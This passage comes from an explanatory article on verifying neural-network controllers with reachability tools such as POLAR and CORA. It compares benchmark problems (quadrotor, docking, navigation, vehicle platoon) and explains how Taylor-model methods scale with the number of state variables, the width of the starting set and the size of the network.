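The quadrotor's initial set has a radius of 0.4 in six of its variables, and the problem runs for 50 steps. It appears to be the same problem that took POLAR 1,271 seconds in 2021. The docking problem has a third as many state variables, but CORA's sets exploded even though simulated trajectories looked stable. In 2023, CORA solved an easier version in which each position coordinate varied by 2 units and the velocity was known exactly. In the 2026 version, each position coordinate varies by 36 units,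 the velocities are uncertain, and the network is four times as wide.

The two navigation rows use the same robot, task and network size. For the second controller, training updated the weights using whole sets of inputs instead of single points. The proof was then about 180 times faster, and CORA no longer had to split the starting set.

### How far the methods scale

A full polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n!·d!) coefficients. For 12 variables and degree 4, that is 1,820, which is manageable for every neuron. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, even a polynomial of degree 2 has 308,505 coefficients per neuron, so Taylor models in all the pixels are impractical for image classifiers.

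The largest plants in these benchmarks have 12 state variables. POLAR has handled more in special cases, such as the line of 50 vehicles with 200 state variables in the last section. A full polynomial of degree 4 in 200 variables would have 70 million coefficients. Computing with it is feasible only if most of them are zero or negligible, as expected when each vehicle reacts mainly to the one ahead.

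Network size is less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues varied the quadrotor's controller from two to five hidden layers and from 64 to 200 neurons per layer. POLAR proved the property every time, and its running time rose moderately. Widening the starting set raised the running time much faster, because the polynomials then need more terms to represent how the state depends on its starting point.
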